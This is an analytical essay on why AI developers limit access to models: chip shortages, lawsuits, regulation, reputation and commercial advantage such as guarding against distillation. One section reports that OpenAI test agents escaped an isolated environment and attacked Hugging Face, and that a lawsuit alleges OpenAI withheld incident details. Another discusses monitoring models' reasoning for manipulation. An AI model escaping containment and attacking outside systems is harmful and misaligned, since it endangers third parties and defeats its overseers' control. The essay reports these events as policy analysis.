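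OpenAI's pause on new $20-a-month subscriptions is one of the clearest cases of a developer restricting access mainly because it lacked computing power. The company reopened sign-ups when it had more chips. Existing subscribers kept using the same model throughout, so concerns about the model's safety can't explain the pause.

OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 for the same stated reason. Altman said the company was out of GPUs and needed tens of thousands more, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI faces GPU shortage at launch GPT-4.5*. OpenAI rationed access through both a queue and price. Subscribers to the $200 plan got the model first, and Plus subscribers were due to follow a week later. API customers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens.

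A month later ChatGPT's new image generator became so popular that Altman posted on 27 March that "our GPUs are melting". He announced temporary rate limits while OpenAI made the tool more efficient, and said that free users would soon get three images a day (TechRadar, *‘Our GPUs are melting’*, 2025). On 1 April he warned that new releases would be late and the service sometimes slow because of "capacity challenges". NE Herald (2025) reported that he opened the image generator to all free users the same day. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept slow service to reach more people, so even in a real shortage it had some choice about whom to restrict.

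Altman's remark in August 2025 about models that OpenAI was holding back is weaker evidence. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes him as saying of the company's better models that "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". The launch had just been poorly received and he expected to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, so he had reason to say that better models existed and that only a lack of chips kept them from the public. He didn't name the models, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI released them once it had more chips.

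His other statements that month give the remark some support. According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), a growing share of OpenAI's capacity was going to answering queries rather than training new models. VentureBeat reported that Altman also explained how OpenAI would ration GPT-5, saying it would serve API demand up to the capacity it had already allocated and the commitments it had made to customers. OpenAI would not have needed to set such priorities if it had had plenty of chips.

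### Anthropic's limits before the SpaceX deal

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its existing limit, which reset every five hours. The five-hour limit keeps a subscriber from using too much at once, but without a weekly limit, a subscriber could still use the full allowance day and night. In an email explaining the change, Anthropic wrote that account sharing, reselling and round-the-clock use were "impacting system capacity for all". The forum user thebestmoshe posted the email in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*.

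Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, a separate weekly limit. Most subscribers to the $100 plan could expect 140 to 280 hours a week of the smaller Sonnet 4, but only 15 to 35 hours of Opus 4. Anthropic expected few subscribers to notice, but VentureBeat reported complaints from developers that Anthropic was punishing many people for the actions of a few.

In March 2026 Anthropic began rationing use of Claude by time of day. From 13 to 28 March it doubled users' five-hour allowance except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the promotion ended, it also made the allowance run out faster during those weekday morning hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported an Anthropic employee's estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Subscribers to the cheapest paid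 plan were affected most, while only about 2% of those on the $200 plan would see a real difference.

A safety motive can't explain a limit like this, because a dangerous request is equally dangerous at nine in the morning and at noon, whether or not the user pays $200. Anthropic was also visibly short of servers. The Information reported that its annualized sales had more than doubled in two months, to $19 billion, and that Claude's reliability had slipped because capacity had not kept up.

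### What followed the new chips

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Musk explained in a post, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, that his company could spare the capacity because it had moved its own training to a newer site.

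Anthropic loosened its limits the same day. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans, ending the tool's peak-hours reduction for Pro and Max subscribers, and raising API limits for its Opus models. For API customers at the lowest tier, the cap on input tokens per minute rose to 16 times its old level and the cap on output tokens rose tenfold, according to figures in 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*. The free plan got no increase.

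Amodei said on stage that the deal was meant to raise subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). The timing supports him, but not perfectly. Anthropic raised the limits at once, although it expected the new capacity to arrive over the month, so it must have already had some spare capacity or been willing to risk a few weeks of shortage. It also credited other recent compute deals for the higher limits. Anthropic would have timed the announcement the same way if it had wanted good publicity for its developer conference.

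The summer's changes are a better test, because Anthropic's limits went down as well as up. On 13 May, Anthropic temporarily raised weekly limits by 50%, and it kept extending the increase. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, counted the extension of 18 August as the fourth. Anthropic said then that it hoped to make the increase permanent, but warned that strong demand might make capacity tight in the following weeks.

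Eleven days later, Anthropic announced a permanent increase of 25%, starting on 14 September. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported this as a rise, which was true relative to the original limits. But subscribers had been getting 150% of the original allowance and would now get 125%, a cut of 17%. Anthropic gave that figure in the post that Reece (2026) quotes, and Reece called the change "actually bad news". Anthropic would probably not have cut the limits after a summer of extensions if it had been adjusting them only to please customers. A shortage of computing power explains the increase in May, the warning in August and the cut in September.

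Competition also affects the limits. On 30 October Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. A day earlier, according to 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026), OpenAI had doubled the allowances for Codex and ChatGPT Work on several plans. The Chinese news report treated Anthropic's move as part of a competition for subscribers. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public.

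Anthropic's concession was limited. Weekly allowances stayed the same, so Ultra subscribers can use their tokens faster but get no more of them. This suggests that competition gave Anthropic a reason to make a concession, but that computing capacity still limited its size. In late 2026 Anthropic lists three limits for the $100 Max plan: a five-hour limit, a weekly limit for all models and a separate weekly limit for Fable. Verified Ultra subscribers have only the two weekly limits.

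A shortage can be partly a choice, because developers decide how many chips to reserve for training. A company that says it can't serve more customers may mean that it would rather train its next model. It could also raise prices until demand fell to match its supply. A shortage therefore doesn't leave a company without alternatives. Even so, limiting access because of a shortage is not a safety measure, and the supply of chips still helps to predict when the limit will loosen.

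### Limits against abuse and limits for safety

Some limits do curb abuse, which is attractive partly because of subscriptions' low prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that someone who buys a $200 Claude plan could resell the tokens at half of list price for about $4,000 a month. Several people can also share one account, or a scraper can use it to collect answers for distillation. A cap makes each account less valuable to them, but they can open more accounts, so it works best when the developer also checks who its customers are.

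On the Ultra plan, the five-hour limit remains only for some newer accounts, until Anthropic has verified them. Anthropic says this is a measure against fraud and abuse, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic automatically checks things such as account and payment history, and confirming a phone number isn't enough, according to 林's *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (2026). More chips alone would therefore not be a reason to lift this limit, and a customer with a good payment record can be freed from it even if Anthropic's capacity stays the same.

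As in OpenAI's API documentation, "abuse" in these announcements mostly means misusing the service, not using the model to hurt someone. The weekly limits of 2025 would have been nearly useless for preventing harm, since the $100 plan allowed at least 140 hours of Sonnet 4 in a 168-hour week, and someone looking for help with a weapon might need only an afternoon.

OpenAI openly attributed its GPT-4 caps, the pause in sign-ups, the staggered GPT-4.5 launch and the image limits to capacity. Anthropic did the same with its weekly limits, though it also blamed account sharing and reselling. OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement discussed safety separately. More than 50 experts had tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests, but the company did not present the message cap as one of these protections. Critics who accuse developers of passing off chip shortages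 as safety measures often blur this distinction.

There are exceptions. In 2023, for example, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot because the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones. A restriction can also have both kinds of reason, as with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered dangerous and had described in a leaked draft as "very expensive" to serve.

Fable's separate weekly limit is harder to classify, because Anthropic's description of its plans gives no reason for it. Anthropic also singled out its most capable model in 2025, when it limited Opus 4 and attributed the new limits to strain on its systems. Fable's limit also lets subscribers ask the model anything until their allowance runs out, so a shortage of computing power is the likelier explanation. That explanation would be nearly certain if Anthropic raised the limit soon after getting more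 chips, without announcing any new safeguards.

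## Checking for legal and reputational risk

Companies readily admit that they are short of chips but seldom say that they restricted a model on their lawyers' advice, so an outsider usually has to infer a legal motive from when a restriction began and whom it covers. If fear of lawsuits or fines was the deciding motive, the restriction should be tightest where the law is strictest and should often start soon after a legal claim. It should also protect identifiable victims who could sue or on whose behalf a government could sue.

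### How the law reaches a developer

Under US law, someone harmed by a model usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, treats that requirement as a serious gap, because a careful developer can still cause a disaster. Strict liability would make the developer liable even if it had taken reasonable care. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that courts should apply strict liability to the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems, as they do to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

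Product liability makes a seller responsible for a defective product. Software companies have mostly escaped it because the law developed around physical objects and physical injuries. Florida tried to change that in June 2026, when it became the first US state to sue OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, the state treats ChatGPT as a product and alleges that the free version has no real age verification. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

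Developers also face copyright holders, who tend to be well organised and able to pay for lawyers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. That autumn OpenAI launched its video app Sora, and within days Altman promised copyright holders more control over the use of their characters. At the request of Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, OpenAI then stopped the app from depicting him.

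Regulators can also impose fines. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, the most serious violations can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $400 million if that revenue is $10 billion.

A developer can reduce these risks without restricting access to a model. It can disclaim responsibility in its contracts, or make an agent ask for approval before each step, which may shift some responsibility to the user.

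### Google's LaMDA and Microsoft's Bing

In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked executives whether the company had missed an opportunity. Google had not made its own conversational model, LaMDA, generally available. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes a CNBC report in which Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

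The Google executives' remarks are better evidence of a reputational motive than most companies provide, because the executives were talking to their own staff and concern for the brand is a less flattering reason than concern for the public. They also worried that the chatbot would give convincing but wrong answers, which could harm users as well as Google. But a startup's chatbot could mislead its users just as badly, so Dean's comparison of Google with a startup suggests that reputation made the difference. Google could reply that its mistakes would reach far more people.

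Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, before it had solved the problem of wrong answers. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first promotional material, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Mollman (2023) reported that employees were soon pressing Pichai about the company's plans, as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing gained ground. Delay had become a risk to Google's reputation, as well as mistakes. A rival's release can therefore lead a company to drop a restriction it adopted to protect its reputation, although the release does little to reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

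Microsoft limited conversations with Bing's chatbot on 17 February 2023, ten days after launching it. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, had reported the same day that Microsoft was considering limits because of the emotional replies that journalists had described. According to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits*, users could have five turns per session and 50 a day, with each turn consisting of one question and its reply.

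The limit affected few people. According to Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT is getting limited to just 5 questions per session*, Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company began to loosen the limit almost at once. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported that it rose to six turns per session the following Tuesday. By 25 March, the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

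A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the session limit, because a user who reached it could immediately start a new session, up to ten times a day. The limit did prevent the long conversations in which Bing behaved strangely. Those conversations could upset users and embarrass Microsoft, and either risk alone would probably have been reason enough for the limit. To tell the motives apart, an outsider would need to know how often Bing misbehaved in long conversations before each increase in the limit. If the rate had fallen, Microsoft was probably loosening the limit because the chatbot had improved. If not, it may have been waiting for the bad publicity to fade.

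### Models and features withheld from the EU

A restriction that applies only in some countries often has a legal cause, since a model is about as dangerous in France as in Britain. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main difficulty was how the GDPR applied to training models on Europeans' data. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, which had a nearly identical privacy law, because it was less uncertain about what British regulators would accept.

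When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the multimodal versions excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use the text-only versions, as well as products that others had built with the multimodal ones. Safety can't explain this pattern, because the weights were available for download elsewhere and a licence would hardly stop a criminal from copying them. Legal risk explains it better, although Meta was also campaigning against EU rules at the time and could put pressure on regulators by publicly blaming them.

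Google's delay in bringing Bard to the EU shows that a delay with a legal cause can look like an ordinary product delay. Google opened Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in the EU, said it had not received enough information about how Bard would protect personal data. Bard arrived in the EU on 13 July, after Google made changes to satisfy the regulator. Google announced support for more than 40 languages on the same day, so anyone who knew only the dates might have blamed translation, even though Bard already worked in English and was still unavailable in Ireland.

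Most cases are harder to check, because regulators rarely comment on products that haven't launched. A feature may reach one country late because the developer is still translating it or testing its safeguards in the local language. The developer may also be waiting for a routine legal review that it expects to pass, in which case the law mainly affects the launch date.

Outsiders seldom see the legal advice behind these decisions because it is usually confidential. A memo in which an employee calls a product dangerous could also become evidence in court, so companies have good reason to avoid putting such worries in writing. The LaMDA explanation became public only because CNBC learned what executives had said at an internal meeting. Companies are therefore likely to overstate legal reasons when they want a law changed and to understate them when they fear being sued.

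### Restrictions after lawsuits

Restrictions on teenagers have followed lawsuits especially closely. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Two more families sued that December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. On 28 October 2025 two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

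OpenAI moved faster, launching parental controls on 29 September 2025 after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company on 26 August. Between those dates, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about its products' effects on children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also examining OpenAI's plans to restructure, so the company had another reason to satisfy him. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that by late September he was "encouraged" by the company's response.

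The sequence does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear of liability, because a company can also learn from a lawsuit about a danger it had overlooked. But the family alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm while he was alive. If so, the company had much of the information before the suit, and the suit added costs and publicity.

Looking at who remained unprotected can also help identify the motive. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that it would relax the restrictions in most cases. Either a safety motive or concern about lawsuits would lead a company to protect children first, because they are more vulnerable than adults and make unusually sympathetic plaintiffs.

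OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, two months after Florida sued the company. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and by then OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by making its product safer or by making fewer promises about it. Making fewer promises would protect only the developer, and it would leave outsiders with fewer published standards to judge the company by.

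### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over what its AI agents did during tests. In July, hundreds of agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI put safeguards on its public models but deliberately omitted or removed them during experiments, and that it missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks.

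If the allegation is right, OpenAI protected the public more carefully from the models it sold than from the models it was testing. This is roughly what we would expect if customers' claims drove its restrictions, since people outside the company did not know about the tests and had no reason to complain. The explanation may also be technical, since researchers often need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. That would justify testing an unprotected model, but not connecting it to an environment from which it could reach the internet.

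OpenAI had tightened its tests before California sued. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes more isolated environments, stricter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, which OpenAI had set out in its report of 26 August. Bonta announced his investigation in September. The lawsuit therefore can't have caused these measures, though OpenAI could easily have foreseen legal trouble after the attack.

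OpenAI announced no new restriction in its reply to California's lawsuit. Its spokesman listed steps the company had taken since July and said that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the state wins the court-ordered changes it wants, the resulting restrictions will not be voluntary.

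The possible penalties show how loosely liability can follow harm. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion, although the attack itself would have been exactly the same. The state has also asked for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, so the penalties are only part of what OpenAI could lose.

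The case also gives companies a reason to disclose less. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the incidents, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's accusation that the company withheld details of the rest. Yet several of the October complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Liability is a better incentive for safety if a company is worse off hiding an incident than reporting it.

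### When liability serves safety

A company's legal and safety motives for restricting a model often don't compete, though critics who say it acted "only" to avoid lawsuits assume they do. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that advanced AI creates risks for people outside the company that the company doesn't pay for, which economists call a negative externality. Liability makes the company pay, so even executives who care only about profit have a reason to prevent harm.

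In such a case safety and liability are both deciding motives, because the company wouldn't restrict a harmless model, or a dangerous one that nobody could sue over. Someone relying on the restriction may be better off with this legal incentive than with a chief executive's good intentions, because a successor would face the same law. But a settlement or a new legal immunity could remove the incentive while the danger remains.

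The argument works only if the law holds people liable for the harm they cause, and often it doesn't. Liability depends on who can sue, what they can prove and whom a court will hold responsible. The King estate could protect one man's image with a request, but thousands of people who each received slightly worse medical advice might never learn that they had a claim. A developer that reacts only to legal risk will focus on preventing the harms that give rise to the strongest claims.

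Some dangers fall outside the liability system. A post from LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that if one company's launch pushes its rivals to release unsafe models, a court could not feasibly hold the first company responsible for the resulting harm. Anthropic said it held Claude back in 2022 to avoid that kind of race. Whatever its real motive was, it is unlikely to have been fear of being sued for starting one.

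Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments write proper rules. Weil's case for liability is stronger for frequent, visible injuries than for rare catastrophes, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that cause more harm than they can pay for. The law calls them judgment-proof. A company's losses stop at the point of bankruptcy, so under strict liability its expected bill is

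expected liability = chance of the harm × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. A company with $10 billion in assets and no insurance can lose only those assets, so its expected liability is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $900 million. If the harm were $100 million instead, the company could pay in full, so its expected liability would equal the whole expected loss of $1 million.

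Liability alone may not give a company enough reason to impose a restriction that would benefit society. Suppose a restriction would cost the company $80 million in lost sales and cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall by $500 million, so the restriction would be well worth having. But the company's expected liability would fall by only $50 million. If reducing liability were its only reason to restrict the model, it would release the model without the restriction.

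A negligence rule can give a better result, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts treated the restriction as reasonable care, imposing it would remove the company's entire $100 million of expected liability, so the company would be willing to spend $80 million on it. The company would again refuse if the restriction cost $120 million, even though society would still gain. The result also depends on the company knowing in advance what courts will require, which is difficult when hardly any have ruled on the question.

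The numbers are invented, and the largest developers have far more than $10 billion. Greater wealth narrows the gap for a given disaster, but a pandemic could cost trillions. A company can also widen the gap by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. But executives may fear more than damages, since a catastrophe could also bring prison, disgrace or their own deaths. The calculation shows only that the threat of lawsuits is too weak to produce the right restrictions by itself.

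LawAI describes punishing near misses more heavily as one possible remedy. If a smaller accident with the same cause had a 10% chance of happening, a court could make up the missing $900 million by awarding punitive damages of $9 billion, since 10% of $9 billion is $900 million. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so an accident that caused $10 million in harm would normally support at most $90 million. Punishing near misses also does nothing about a disaster that happens without a near miss first.

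### Insurers

Insurance can make up for a company's lack of assets and give the insurer a reason to check the company's precautions. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that requiring insurance tends to improve companies' incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When insurers can't, insurance weakens those incentives, because a careless customer pays the same premium as a careful one.

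Insurers are increasingly trying to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Policies without such exclusions may cover this harm even if they do not mention it. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). These are ordinary business policies, so the exclusions will probably first affect companies that use AI. If those companies lose their cover, they may ask developers to accept more of the liability or to supply more restricted products.

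The exclusions reflect uncertainty more than actual losses. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, referred in October to "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so Doyle had a reason to argue against broad exclusions. A lawyer Jergler interviewed thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. That would be more useful for safety, because an insurer has to find out which precautions matter before it can set a price.

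*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for disasters that no private insurer will cover, with fees based on each developer's risk. Developers would owe the fees before any disaster, so they could not avoid them by going bankrupt afterwards. A proposal in Lawfare would instead make the leading AI companies jointly pay for any catastrophic damage that one of them could not afford. Each company would then have a financial reason to object when a rival lifted a restriction too early.

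## Checking for commercial advantage

A developer can profit from restricting access. If it keeps its methods secret, rivals have to spend time and money working them out. If it limits what users can collect from a model, distillation becomes harder. If it reserves its best model for its own products or its largest customers, it can sell things that nobody else can build. Each of these practices also has a safety argument behind it, because published methods help careless developers, distilled copies may lack safeguards, and a small group of customers is easier to vet. Commercial benefit is therefore weak evidence of why a developer imposed a restriction. Better evidence is what insiders wrote before they had anything to sell, and what they did once a rival released the same thing for free.

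### Secrecy about methods

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued for secrecy before the organisation had any products. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, he wrote to Elon Musk and other co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the finished technology, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI, which published the exchange in 2024 in response to a lawsuit by Musk.

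Sutskever's reason was safety. He argued that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product, so it had no sales to protect. But even then, its openness was partly a way to attract researchers. UPI (2024) quotes Sutskever's view that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

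The email is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent its safety argument later to excuse a commercial decision, but it is weaker evidence about what OpenAI did seven years later, when it had paying customers and competitors.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, without saying which mattered more. That same week, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same.

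Sutskever's admission deserves more weight than the technical report's wording because safety was the more flattering reason. It also comes close to answering the counterfactual test. By his account, OpenAI would have kept GPT-4's methods secret in 2023 even without the safety concern, but might well have published more without competitors.

### OpenAI's hidden reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, it hid this text and showed users a summary instead. OpenAI said it had weighed factors including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning.

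The monitoring argument is serious. If OpenAI never trains the reasoning to look acceptable, the text is more likely to reveal what the model is doing, and staff can check it for signs of manipulation. But untrained reasoning may contain things that a company would not want its customers to read. Showing it would create pressure to clean it up, which would make it less useful for monitoring. This explains why OpenAI would hide the text from ordinary ChatGPT users, but it is a weaker explanation for hiding it from a programmer who would accept an occasional unpleasant sentence.

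Competitive advantage explains why developers would hide a model's reasoning. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning shows how to reach it, so a rival learns much more from the reasoning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, suggests in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that reasoning text is disproportionately useful for training other models. He also suspects that developers can't fully stop people from extracting it without making their models less intelligent. If he is right, developers tolerate some copying because preventing it would lose them more sales than the copying does.

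In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed its reasoning in full, while OpenAI's policy was to hide the full reasoning of its own models. Within two weeks Altman told users on Reddit that OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 for the change. OpenAI's chief product officer added that showing all of it would lead competitors to distill the models. In early February OpenAI began showing fuller summaries for its o3-mini model, but it still withheld the original text.

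In those few weeks, a rival had begun to offer customers the view of a model's reasoning that OpenAI refused them. Showing that reasoning had not become any safer. OpenAI gave way on the part customers wanted but withheld the part most useful for distillation.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss, whose reasoning anyone can read in full. It advised developers not to show that text directly to their users, so its worry about raw reasoning was probably genuine. But OpenAI still released the text where rivals had less to gain from copying it. Competitive advantage therefore looks like the deciding motive for hiding its other models' reasoning, although monitoring also matters most in the strongest models.

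### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

which an honest programmer might exceed in a few weeks. A usage cap tight enough to stop this would also stop a lot of ordinary customers. A developer does better to look for patterns across accounts, and Anthropic included a classifier for distillation attempts among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

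Anthropic gave a safety reason for the classifier when it launched the model. It said it had found large-scale attempts to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and that copies of Fable's abilities could spread "without the appropriate safeguards". There is also a commercial reason. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that others, mostly in China, then distill and give away. The companies may never recover their costs if a free alternative is soon good enough.

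In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on every side. He writes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. He doesn't dismiss the safety argument. Safeguards on a closed model can fail, but he compares an open model to a pistol left on the table and a closed one to a pistol locked in a cabinet. He adds that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

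One way to distinguish safety motives from commercial ones is to look at which copies a developer objects to. A company worried only about unsafe copies would have little objection to a competitor with equally strong safeguards, and it would care much more about the copying of virology skills than of a pleasant writing style. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models makes no exception for safe ones, so the contract protects its business, though the classifier may also serve other purposes.

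### Meta's change of course

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter in favour of open weights. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, but he also acknowledged that openness served Meta's business. Meta did not sell access to models, so giving Llama away cost it no revenue. It also did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

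A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". At about the same time, he told investors that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, kept its weights private, and said it hoped to open later versions.

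These are nearly the same reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-3 in 2020. Size is again the weakest. Safety may have influenced Meta, but its 2024 letter suggests a simpler explanation. A company that trails its rivals and sells no models gains when models become cheap. By 2025 Meta was spending enormous sums on researchers and data centres to catch up, and a model as good as its rivals' would be worth much more to it if it kept the weights private.

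Meta's openness was therefore a business decision too. Anyone who suspects a commercial motive whenever a company restricts access to a model should be equally suspicious when a company releases one openly.

### Fable 5's limits on AI development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post described new safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. If a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and Anthropic told the user. The post did not mention another safeguard, which covered requests to help build frontier language models. That safeguard appeared on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

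Users who triggered this safeguard would still get answers from Fable, but worse ones, and Anthropic would not tell them. Typical cases were designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. The original passage, which Thompson quotes, named three possible methods:

- Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model.
- It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.
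- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a cheap form of extra training that changes a model's behaviour by adjusting a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 gave the safety reason. It said that even if Anthropic's own models were safe, the company might be helping developers with weaker safeguards build dangerous ones sooner. Those developers could distill Anthropic's models or study them to work out its methods. Anthropic's success could also draw more investment into the industry. But the company admitted it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development makes the world more or less safe. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

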